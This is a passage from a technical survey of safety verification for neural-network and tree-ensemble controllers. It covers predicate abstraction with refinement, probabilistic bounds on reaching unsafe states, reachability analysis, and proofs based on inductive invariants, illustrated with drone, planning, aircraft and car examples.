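| Witness splitting | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Witness splitting does nearly as well with half the predicates. The network never hovers in the group with x < 4 and y > 1, and always hovers in the group with x ≥ 4 and y ≤ 1. The other two groups are mixed because the network's decision boundary is diagonal. The single predicate "x − y ≥ 2" would sort all 36 states correctly, but neither method can produce it from these two states.

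If the network deviates later in the run, the loop also adds the weakest preconditions of the new thresholds for the earlier steps. For example, "x < 4" after one hovering move becomes "x < 5" before it.

### Why the loop ends

The drone has only 36 states, and every refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group. The loop can therefore refine at most 35 times before every state has its own group, when no path can be spurious.

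Each refinement separates two states that were in the same group. Every witness along the abstract path makes one move, and the resulting state is in the same group as the next witness but need not be identical to it. If the new predicates separate any such pair, they have split a group. Otherwise, the weakest preconditions carry the truth value of the new condition from one witness to the next along the whole path. The real run and the chain of witnesses end with different truth values, so they must also start with different ones. The new predicates therefore separate the real start state from the first witness, although both were in the same group before.

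Larger problems have so many states that this argument gives no useful limit on the running time. It also doesn't apply to models with real-valued variables, which have infinitely many states.

### Searching towards the unsafe states

The early rounds, which have few predicates, could take the most computation. But each round needs only one abstract path to an unsafe state, so the loop can stop building the graph as soon as it finds one. Only the final round has to explore everything reachable, and only if the controller is safe.

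To find a path quickly, the search used by Vinzent and colleagues always expands the abstract state that looks closest to an unsafe one. It measures closeness by counting the predicates whose truth value differs from the one the unsafe condition implies. In the drone's fifth round, a charge below 2 implies that all four predicates are true. An abstract state with x = 5 differs on all four, and one with x = 3 differs on two. If the search has reached both, it expands the state with x = 3 first.

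Without this measure, the loop failed on seven controllers that it could otherwise settle within 12 hours. For one controller with eight blocks, the measure cut the time to find a violation from 28,757 seconds to 169. It didn't help in Transport, where the unsafe condition is a single flag that switches on when an overloaded truck crosses the bridge. The count there is always 0 or 1, so it can't show whether the search is getting closer to a violation.

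The loop also reuses results from earlier rounds. If a move was impossible between two large groups, it is impossible between any smaller groups inside them. If a move was possible, its old witness still proves that the move is possible between two smaller groups, as long as the witness lies in the first and the state it leads to lies in the second. Reusing results made 17 of the runs faster, mostly slightly.

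### Results on 27 controllers

Vinzent and colleagues tested the loop on 27 of the earlier controllers, with the same time and memory limits. They left out Racetrack because simple enumeration solves it easily.

| Problem | Controllers | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, four blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, six blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocksworld, eight blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
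| SlidingTiles | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

With witness splitting, the loop settled all nine controllers with layers of 16 units, six of the nine with 32 and five of the nine with 64. Concretization exclusion settled 17 controllers in total, compared with 20 for witness splitting, but it was often faster on easy problems, where adding many predicates at once does little harm.

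The comparison with nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, was mixed. It has no built-in support for neural networks, so Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into constraints and tried six of nuXmv's methods. Five of these can prove safety in principle, but none did so for any controller. The one closest to policy predicate abstraction didn't finish on a single problem. Adapting refinement to networks therefore seems to matter a great deal for safety proofs. On the unsafe controllers, nuXmv was sometimes faster:

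| Unsafe controller | Steps to the unsafe state | Witness splitting | Fastest nuXmv method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlidingTiles, 16 units, ignores cost counters | 2 | 281 seconds | 17 seconds |
| SlidingTiles, 16 units, uses cost counters | 4 | 8,039 seconds | 811 seconds |
| Eight blocks, 16 units, uses cost counters | 2 | 169 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Transport, 16 units | 1 | 1.3 seconds | 246 seconds |
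| Transport, 32 units | 1 | 64 seconds | 1,500 seconds |
| Transport, 64 units | 1 | 1.4 seconds | 16 seconds |

Vinzent and colleagues describe their advantage in Transport as two orders of magnitude, but it is that large only for the smallest network. All six violations take at most four steps, which suits methods that check short runs first. Someone verifying a new controller could reasonably run both tools at once.

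In Transport, almost all refinements concerned the network's choices, including 20 of the roughly 21 needed before the 32-unit controller's violation appeared. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the loop was trying one start state after another until it found the one from which the network actually breaks the rule. Such a search takes many rounds because each round tests only one concrete run.

They estimate that the method currently reaches its limit at around 80 predicates. This is only a rough guide, since the two safety proofs for SlidingTiles used 123 and 128 predicates, taking more than 11 hours each, while one eight-block controller with 64 units was still at 14 predicates when time ran out. With so few predicates, the delay probably came from the queries about the network rather than the number of abstract states.

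Both SlidingTiles proofs also depend on the old rule for impossible actions. Under the 2024 rule, Vinzent and Hoffmann found the 32-unit and 64-unit controllers unsafe, even though the 2024 definition is more lenient in another respect, since it ignores unsafe states that a run reaches after its goal.

### Choosing only the relevant variables

Witness splitting adds a threshold for every variable on which the reached state and the witness differ, even those that don't affect the network's choice. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to leave out the irrelevant variables in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023). They adapted VeriX, which frees inputs one at a time as long as the decision can't change. Their version starts at the witness and lets each variable move some fraction of the way towards the reached state. A binary search finds the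 smallest fraction at which at least one variable matters.

In the drone example, the witness is x = 4, y = 1 and the reached state is x = 2, y = 2. If the solver treats both variables as real numbers, the network stops hovering once both have moved halfway, to x = 3 and y = 1.5. Either variable could move slightly further on its own without changing the decision. The method therefore frees whichever variable it tests first and keeps the other, so it adds either "x < 4" or "y > 1", but not both.

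They also tried different positions for the threshold: at the witness, halfway to the reached state, or at the fraction found by the binary search. The test covered 18 Blocksworld and SlidingTiles controllers, with ten runs per configuration, because the loop's progress depends on which states the solvers happen to return. At least one configuration succeeded on 16 of them. The fastest on average were:

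| Choice of variables | Controllers on which it was fastest |
|---|---|
| Relevant variables only | 7 |
| All variables that differ | 5 |
| The single most sensitive variable | 3 |
| Random variables and random thresholds | 1 |

No configuration was clearly the best. On nine controllers, every configuration, including the random one, had a running time of the same order of magnitude as the fastest. The times also varied so much between runs that the standard deviation was often as large as the average. Placing the threshold at the witness worked better overall than placing it further away.

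Selecting relevant variables reduced the number of predicates that came from the network's choices, but the loop then added others. For one controller with six blocks and 32 units, the predicates from the network's choices fell from an average of 20 to 11, but the number of rounds rose from 20 to 32 and the total number of predicates barely changed, at 38 and 39. Vinzent and colleagues think their test problems may be too small for the choice of variables to matter much.

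Luck also affected the results. Several configurations, including the original one, now proved the safety of an eight-block controller with 32 units that the earlier study had left undecided. Judging by their average times, probably only about one run in ten finished.

### Tree ensembles and exact search

The loop works with any controller, neural network or not, as long as a solver can decide whether the controller allows a given abstract move. Jain and colleagues applied it to tree ensembles, in which many decision trees each add to the scores of the actions and the controller picks the action with the highest total. Their solver, Veritas, accepts only boxes as conditions, so they encoded other conditions as extra trees that heavily penalise any state that violates them.

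The tree ensembles were trained to imitate neural controllers. In most cases, they made almost the same choices and reached the goal about as often in simulation. Verifying the ensembles was usually much faster, often by orders of magnitude, and some proofs took seconds where verification of the neural controller had timed out after 12 hours. This is a good argument for using trees when the designer is free to choose the type of controller, at least on problems of this size.

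Jain and colleagues also used the loop with real-valued variables for the first time. Their example is a small robot that measures its distance to obstacles and must not drive into a wall that starts a given number of steps away. For one neural controller, the proof took about the same time however far away the wall started. Another neural controller was unsafe, but the ensembles trained to imitate it were safe because they happened to turn just before the wall. So verifying even a close imitation can give a different result from verifying the original.

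Schubert and Höller's *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* offers a strong alternative for tree ensembles that needs no predicates. It stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests, and computes exactly which states the controller can reach after each step, so spurious paths can't arise. Its best configuration settled 27 of 30 ensembles, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction. It was also much faster on the larger problems, taking 138 seconds instead of 3,153 for one ensemble with six blocks.

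In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues adapted the refinement loop to account for the probability of each outcome of an action, which is the main extension for neural controllers.

### Whether the predicates explain the controller

Each predicate the loop found in these planning problems compares one variable with one number, so it is easy to read. Predicates from witness splitting also contain some information about the network, because its decision changes somewhere between the reached state and the witness. But the threshold lies at the witness, not where the decision changes. For example, the predicate "x < 4" separates a charge of 3 from a charge of 4, but the drone hovers at both when y = 1.

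Many of the predicates describe what the environment allows, not what the network chooses. In the default configuration of the 2023 selection study, refinements caused by the network added between 23% and 63% of the predicates for the controllers proved safe. Random thresholds often worked about as well, which is another reason not to read much into any particular predicate.

The size of the set also varies. Vinzent and Hoffmann report that the proofs for four blocks used 10% to 16% of all possible thresholds, while the two for SlidingTiles used 90% and 93%. A set that distinguishes almost every value of every variable is of little use as a summary. A small set can be more informative, because if a variable has no threshold, the safety proof did not need to distinguish between its values.

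The loop never removes a predicate that later ones have made unnecessary. In the drone example, "x < 2" and "y > 1" are enough for the proof, and the other three predicates are left over from earlier rounds. With only these two, it is easy to state why the drone is safe: it starts with x and y both at least 2, hovering doesn't change y, and the network never hovers at x = 2 unless y is 0. One could look for such a reason automatically by deleting predicates one at a time and repeating the proof, but each repetition could take hours for the harder controllers.

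A more direct approach is to build the controller from readable conditions. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues use networks whose hidden units are "and" or "or" combinations of true-or-false statements. A final layer scores each action by adding up weights for the formulas that are true. They trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural controllers on 26 problems and verified them with the same refinement loop.

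Within 24 hours, the loop reached a verdict on 5 of the ordinary networks, 12 of the formula networks trained to copy the teacher's choices, and 16 of those trained to copy the teacher's scores. Most of the verdicts were "unsafe", and the networks trained on scores were sometimes much worse at reaching the goal. But one controller that was proved safe took 43 seconds to verify, compared with 22,528 seconds for its teacher.

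Putrich and colleagues compared statements about single values, such as "x is 3", with conditions taken from the planning model, such as "x = y + 1". The model's conditions made the learned rules about five times smaller and let the loop settle more controllers. Predicates that suit the problem can therefore shorten the rules and help with the proof, although the study didn't test whether people understand the rules.

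## Bounding the probability of reaching an unsafe state

A proof that a controller never reaches an unsafe state has to cover every outcome of every action, however unlikely. In a random environment, the claim is often false, so it can't be proved. Suppose the drone from the earlier examples can meet a gust of wind, so that hovering uses one unit of charge with probability 0.9 and three units with probability 0.1. As before, the drone starts with a charge of x = 5, needs y = 2 to fly home, and hovers only if x − y is above 1.5. Its charge must not fall below 2.

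If the gust comes during the first hover, the charge drops to 2 and the drone flies home. If no gust comes, it hovers twice and flies home with a charge of 3. But if the gust comes during the second hover, the charge drops from 4 to 1. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%.

A method that ignores probabilities would call this drone unsafe even if the chance of a gust were one in a billion. It is more useful to check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below an acceptable limit, such as 10%.

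Some choices may have no known probability. For instance, gusts might have a probability of 0.1 in calm weather and 0.2 in a storm, while the probability of a storm is unknown. The analysis then assumes the worst choice at every step. The worst case here is calm weather for the first hover and a storm for the second, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. A constant storm gives 16%, because an early gust sends the drone home. Researchers call the rule that makes these choices an adversary.

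### Adding probabilities to predicate abstraction

In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues extended policy predicate abstraction to such environments. They call a controller safe if, for every start state and every adversary, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most a chosen bound p.

An abstract move now leads to several abstract states, each with its own probability, and a single concrete state must produce all the outcomes. In calm weather and with only the predicate "x < 2", hovering leads from "false" back to "false" with probability 0.9 and to "true" with probability 0.1. The state x = 4, y = 2 is a witness because hovering there leaves a charge of 3 or 1. These queries are longer than the earlier ones, but most actions have few outcomes, so building the graph took only slightly more time.

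The program then looks for the adversary and the abstract start state that make a violation most likely. The resulting probability is an upper bound on the true one. For the drone, this bound is at first 100%, although the true value is 9%. The bound is so loose because the hovering move can return to the same abstract state, so in the abstraction the drone can keep hovering until a gust comes.

### Counterexamples made of several paths

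When probabilities are not considered, one path to an unsafe state is enough to refute safety, but a single path may be too unlikely to exceed a probability bound p. The program therefore collects abstract paths, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to more than p.

If the environment or the network rules out one of these paths, the path is spurious, and the program adds predicates much as it does without probabilities. The drone's most likely abstract path has a gust during the first hover. That gust actually leaves a charge of 2, so the program adds the predicate "x < 5", which shows whether a gust would take the charge below 2.

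A set of paths can also fail to prove that the bound is exceeded even when every path in it is real. Suppose the bound p is 0.1 and the program has found two paths with probabilities 0.06 and 0.05, which add up to 0.11. If the first path requires a start with y = 1 and the second a start with y = 2, no real start state allows both, so the two paths contribute at most 0.06 to the probability of a violation.

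Paths not yet collected might still make up the difference. If the abstract counterexample has a total probability of 0.13, they add at most 0.02, so no start state's probability can exceed 0.08 and the counterexample is spurious. If the total is 0.2, they could add 0.09, and the program has to collect more paths. Once the program has shown that the counterexample is spurious, it separates the start states with a new predicate, here "y ≤ 1".

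The network can cause the same problem, because the environment may allow both paths from a common start state even though the network follows them only from different ones. An exact check would have to find the start state from which the network's real paths have the highest total probability, and few solvers support this for networks. Vinzent and colleagues instead pick one promising set of paths and check whether the network follows all of them from a common start state. If it doesn't, the program refines the abstraction, even though another set might have proved a violation. This extra refinement can delay a correct verdict but can't cause a wrong one, and the loop still always ends.

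### Upper and lower bounds

The program can also estimate the probability without a bound chosen in advance. Every abstraction gives an upper bound, and every set of paths that the network follows from a common start gives a lower bound. The program changes p in steps of 0.05, keeps the predicates it has found, and stops when the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart. If it runs out of time, the current bounds are still valid.

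Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 cases based on their earlier planning problems, which they changed so that bad luck could cause a violation. For example, blocks can fall onto the table, and a truck carrying more than one package may drop one. The time and memory limits were the same as before. Some of the results were:

| Controller | Probability of a violation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Four blocks, 16 units per layer | 37% to 41% | 18 seconds |
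| Four blocks, 64 units | 17% to 19% | 7,553 seconds |
| Six blocks, 32 units | 27% to 30% | 14,227 seconds |
| Eight blocks, 16 units | 95% to 100% | 454 seconds |
| Four blocks, 16 units, possible actions only | 41% to 65% | Ran out |
| Transport, 16 units | 10% to 100% | Ran out |

The program finished in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of these, it found that the worst-case probability was at least 95%. The upper bound was clearly below 100% in only nine of all 32 cases, and the lowest upper bound was 19%. The method can therefore give informative bounds, but these experiments don't show whether it could prove a limit like one in a million, which a safety engineer might need.

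Analysing counterexamples was often the slowest part. In eight cases, the set grew to more than 10,000 paths, and six of those runs didn't finish. Controllers restricted to possible actions were especially difficult, and nine of those 13 cases ran out of time or memory.

Checking one chosen bound was sometimes much faster than searching for a range. For one controller with four blocks, proving a bound of 50% took 399 seconds with the direct check and 1,145 seconds with the search. But when the same problem was restricted to possible actions, the direct check of 50% failed, while the search proved that bound in 2,056 seconds.

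Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, ePMC, Modest and PET. None accepts a neural network as input, so they translated each network into the tool's own language. For three of the tools, they also had to round the network's values. The model checkers failed in every case but one. Storm solved a six-block controller in 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80.

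Connecting the network differently might have helped. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that lets Storm call the network while it builds the model, without translating the network. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains that Storm can also limit its search to the most relevant states. Storm would still have to handle many concrete states, but this approach would be a fairer test of what model checkers can do.

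### Controllers that choose at random

Some controllers choose each action at random, using probabilities that the network returns, such as 70% for braking and 30% for accelerating. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) bounds the probability that such a controller fails within a fixed number of steps. The states are continuous, and the environment is a known deterministic function.

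For a single start state, one could add up the probabilities of all failing runs, since three actions and six steps give at most 729 runs. But a start region contains infinitely many states, so Bacci and Parker group them into template polyhedra, which are flat-sided regions whose sides can face only in directions from a fixed list. Boxes are the simplest kind, and octagons add diagonal sides.

For each region, an optimiser calculates the lowest and highest scores the network can give each action. These limits give an interval for the action's probability. If an interval is too wide, the program samples 1,000 points to decide where to split the region. The analysis then uses whichever probabilities within the intervals make failure most likely.

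Suppose a car in some region either accelerates and crashes, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, or brakes and stays in the region. Over two steps, the upper bound on the probability of a crash is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If the real probability of accelerating is 0.1 everywhere in the region, the true risk is 0.19. Narrower intervals bring the bound closer to the true risk but require more regions.

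Bacci and Parker tested three problems, mostly with as many steps as they could check in three hours:

| Problem | Steps | Shape of regions | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | Boxes | 0.6% | 91 minutes |
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | Octagons | 0% | 111 minutes |
| Following another car | 7 | Boxes | 4.0% | 176 minutes |
| Following another car | 7 | Octagons | 3.1% | 152 minutes |
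| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | Boxes | 5.7% | 69 minutes |

Reusing earlier regions that contain a new region reduced the time for the ball with boxes to 30 minutes but raised the bound to 63%.

The result for the two cars shows that a bound over a short time can guarantee little. The following car may start 3 metres behind the other and 4 m/s faster, and it can brake at only 1 m/s². It would need a gap of 8 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so it crashes after about 0.84 seconds even if it brakes constantly. A bound of 3.1% is possible only because the seven steps end before the crash.

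In an earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker analysed controllers that always choose the same action in the same state but whose hardware can fail. For example, an action might have no effect or happen twice. Their method uses boxes and also identifies start regions where the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a chosen limit.

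### Aircraft that respond unpredictably

In *Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues studied networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) If an analysis allows both aircraft a wide enough range of accelerations, some very unlikely combination will probably cause a collision. Under a yes-or-no method, the whole system then counts as unsafe.

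Their method divides the input space into boxes, which they call cells, and uses a network verifier to find the advisories that are possible in each. It then calculates an upper bound P(c) on the probability of a collision from each cell c:

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ × max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′).

A(c) is the set of advisories possible in cell c, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th random outcome, and Cᵢ is the set of cells it could lead to. Cells that overlap the collision region have P(c) = 1. The formula uses the worst possible advisory in each cell and the worst next cell for each outcome, so large cells can make the bound far too high.

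Katz and colleagues therefore split cells where the network's advisory changes, and also where the possible next cells have very different collision probabilities. In a simplified test with a fixed vertical speed for the other aircraft, the effect was dramatic:

| Cells split | Number of cells | Time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the advisory changes | 340,000 | 157 seconds | 100% |
| Also where next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 seconds | 37.2% |
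| Also where next cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 seconds | 3.05% |
| Also where advisories differ in risk by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 seconds | 2.68% |

Making every cell as small as the smallest ones would have required 236 million.

The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that the probability of a near-collision is below 6.05% for every encounter that starts 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. An encounter counts as a near-collision if the aircraft are also less than 100 feet apart vertically. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound is 4.73%, and simulations gave similar but slightly lower probabilities.

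These figures depend on the assumed behaviour of the aircraft. The model is cautious in some ways, since the pilot reacts a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. But it also assumes that each second, the other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability. Ten upward accelerations in a row would produce a climb of about 2,400 feet per minute. The probability of this in the model is one in 59,049, although a real pilot starting a climb might accelerate this way.

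### What the methods assume about the environment

All three methods need a model of the environment, but they place the randomness in different parts of the system:

| Method | Environment model | Source of randomness | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinzent and colleagues | Whole-number variables, linear rules and known probabilities, with some choices left open | Outcomes of actions | Unlimited |
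| Bacci and Parker (2022) | Known function of continuous variables | The controller's choice of action | Fixed number of steps |
| Katz and colleagues | Continuous variables and finitely many outcomes with known probabilities | Movement of both aircraft | 40 seconds |

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) handle systems with both continuous states and runs of unlimited length. They train a second network to give each state a positive value, which is at most 1 at the start of a run and falls on average at every step until the system reaches its goal. If every unsafe state has a value of at least 100, the probability of reaching one is at most 1%.

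To guarantee safety with a probability of 99.9999%, the function's value at unsafe states would have to be a million, and a function that rises so steeply is hard to verify. Badings and colleagues therefore use its logarithm, which only has to reach about 13.8. Their proofs reached this probability in tests, but they require a known noise distribution and a limit on how abruptly the system responds to small changes. For continuous-time systems, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that its method for training such functions is practical only up to about five dimensions.

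Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to say which approach works best. They also note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. Even small model errors can add up over many steps. If the real probabilities at each step differ from the model's by up to 0.001, the failure probability over 40 steps could be up to four percentage points higher, which would raise the aircraft's bound from about 6% to 10%.

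*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) addresses cases where no reliable model exists. Its goals are to guarantee safety with a chosen probability over a fixed number of steps, and to train controllers that meet this requirement while performing well.

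## Proving safety for controllers of physical systems

A car or an aircraft moves continuously, but its controller updates its action only at intervals. The usual model combines a differential equation for the motion with a network that reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds, and holds its action until the next reading. A safety proof therefore has to cover the motion between readings as well as the state at each reading. A proof can track all possible states forward in time, or it can use a predicate that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

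### Following a set of states forward

Reachability analysis starts with a set of states, usually a box, and repeats the following steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the system could pass through before the next reading, given those outputs.
3. Check that this set doesn't touch the unsafe region.
4. Use the states possible at the next reading as the new starting set.

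If no set touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period covered. Errors accumulate from step to step, which makes this difficult to show.

Suppose a controller reads a deviation x and returns the correction u = −0.5x. The next deviation is x + u, so the deviation halves at each step. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic, as before, treats x and u as unrelated, so it adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the calculated range is about ±58, and the true range is about ±0.001.

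Boxes cause a second kind of error, known as wrapping. Suppose the set of possible states starts as an upright square, and the system rotates it by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright square that encloses the rotated one has twice its area, so the calculated area doubles at each step. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the calculated set has 256 times the area of the true set.

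Most tools reduce the first error by keeping formulas instead of ranges. In the example, x + u simplifies to 0.5x, and the error disappears. For real systems the formulas are approximate, so tools use linear or polynomial expressions plus an error term. They can also use shapes that fit a rotated set better than boxes, or split the starting set into smaller pieces.

### What current tools can prove

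The main comparison of such tools is a yearly "friendly competition" called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its 2026 results for neural network controllers. The competition included four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or starting conditions. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof on some of the benchmarks. It leaves out immrax, which reported only six results and assumes that the network reacts continuously.

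| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 seconds | 6 | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 seconds | 135 seconds | Not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 seconds | 22 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Undecided | 67 seconds | 825 seconds |
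| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 33 seconds | 3,466 seconds | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Smaller starting set only | Undecided | No result |

The three tools also showed that two controllers violate their safety requirements, one for an airplane and the "more robust" one for the double pendulum. A single run that leaves the safe region is enough to prove a violation.

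The two robot controllers have the same architecture, so the difference in verification time comes from their training. The robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points, which made it much easier to verify. Someone who plans to verify a controller should probably consider this before training it.

A proof for a smaller starting set can cover very little of the original set. CORA's proof for the pole on a cart used 40% of each variable's range, which is less than 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe if each of six variables started within 0.004 of zero instead of within 0.4, which is a trillionth of the original volume.

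No tool has solved the docking benchmark. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 plus a small multiple of its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the nonlinear form of this rule. The starting set may also contribute, because its fastest states move at 0.396 and the limit at the closest starting position is 0.403, which leaves an over-approximation almost no room for error. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys the rule when the starting velocities were half as large.

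The tools made little progress between 2025 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 12 benchmarks as the 2026 report and one more tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same cases as before. The most notable change was that JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are much smaller than some networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation.

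### Branch and bound on the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the methods of network verifiers to the closed loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear term in the equations of motion between two linear functions. CLIPPER can then treat the motion like another layer of the network, link all the steps of a run, and propagate linear bounds through them.

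CLIPPER first tries passing a box from one step to the next, which takes less computation than its other methods. If the result is inconclusive, it calculates bounds that depend directly on the starting state, which preserves the relationships between variables and between steps. If these bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem on a unit of the network, on the starting set, or on the state at some later step, an option that has no counterpart in ordinary network verification. With the number of pieces fixed at 96, splitting later states as well as the starting set made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in two tests.

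The tests used the ARCH-COMP benchmarks but replaced continuous motion with discrete steps. Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 cases and CORA, the next best tool, solved eight. But CLIPPER's 10 include four cases in which the required property is false and a tool only had to compute the reachable set. In the cases where the property is true, CLIPPER proved six and CORA proved five.

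CLIPPER was usually faster than CORA, taking 0.5 seconds instead of 60 for cruise control. CORA was faster on a steered vehicle (13 seconds instead of 79) and on both robot controllers. The likely reason is wrapping, because in these cases the set rotates as the vehicle turns and CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or the docking problem in discrete time.

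### A predicate that stays true

All these proofs end after a fixed time, typically a few seconds. A cruise control system has to be safe however long the journey is. For that, one needs an inductive invariant, which is a predicate with three properties:

- It is true of every starting state.
- If it is true of a state, it is also true of every state that can follow.
- It is false of every unsafe state.

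The first two properties guarantee that the predicate is always true, and the third then rules out unsafe states. The proof covers any number of steps because the same argument applies to each one.

For the braking car from the earlier example, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the deceleration of the brakes. The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2a), meaning that the car still has room to stop. After t seconds of full braking, the speed is v − at and the distance is d − vt + at²/2. The remaining margin is

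(d − vt + at²/2) − (v − at)²/(2a) = d − v²/(2a).

Full braking therefore leaves the margin unchanged, and a car that starts with enough room has enough room until it stops.

The controller doesn't have to brake all the time. As in the earlier example, it may let the car coast until the next reading, T seconds later, if d ≥ v²/(2a) + vT. Accelerating at a rate A is safe if

d ≥ v²/(2a) + (A/a + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

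At 10 m/s, with brakes that achieve 5 m/s² and ten readings per second, the car may coast if the obstacle is at least 11 metres away and accelerate at 2 m/s² if it is at least 11.4 metres away. Full braking is always safe between 10 and 11 metres. Rules like these form a control envelope, which specifies the permitted actions in each state and lets the controller choose among them, for example to make the ride more comfortable.

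### From a safety proof to a condition on the network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that uses such envelopes to prove networks safe. It starts with a proof in differential dynamic logic, which can express programs that mix decisions with differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks this proof, which establishes that every controller that stays within the envelope keeps the system safe forever.

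Another tool, ModelPlex, converts the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted actions. It then remains to check whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any state where the invariant is true. If it never does, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time.

Checking single decisions is enough here because the rule comes from a proof about the car's motion. This resolves the earlier objection that a car can follow a verified rule about single decisions and still crash.

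The check is still hard for ordinary network verifiers because the condition contains terms like v² and many nested "and"s and "or"s. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions in a simple standard form. Mosaic, the second part of the method, deals with this in three stages:

1. It encloses each curved boundary between straight lines.
2. It divides the input space into regions and gives a network verifier one linear query for each. For the aircraft networks described below, simply expanding the formula could have produced 39 trillion queries, and Mosaic produced about 19,000.
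3. When the verifier finds a violation, Mosaic works out the surrounding region in which the same units are on. The network is linear there, so a solver can check the original curved condition using only the network's few inputs as variables.

The third stage removes false alarms. In the car example, the line v − 2.5 lies on or below v²/10, so the linear version of the invariant could be d ≥ v − 2.5. This admits a car travelling at 10 m/s when it is 8 metres from the obstacle, too close to stop in time. The verifier might report that the network fails to brake there, but the solver would discard the report because the true invariant requires 10 metres at that speed. This stage makes Mosaic complete as well as sound for networks made of linear pieces.

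Teuber and colleagues applied the method to cruise control behind a car that drives at constant speed. Depending on the size of the network and the chosen lines, their tool took 47 to 300 seconds to prove a network safe or to list every region where it breaks the condition. They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but the analysis showed it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

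The largest test was on vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, which uses a separate network of 270 ReLU units for each previous advisory. The analysis covered all encounters with an altitude difference of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds left before the aircraft meet, assuming the other aircraft flies level.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time in hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
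| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

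In one of the violations, the network's advisory changes from climb to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The two "safe" results don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found violations for both networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

The proof for "do not climb" also depended on Mosaic's exact check, since the linear approximation alone left false alarms.

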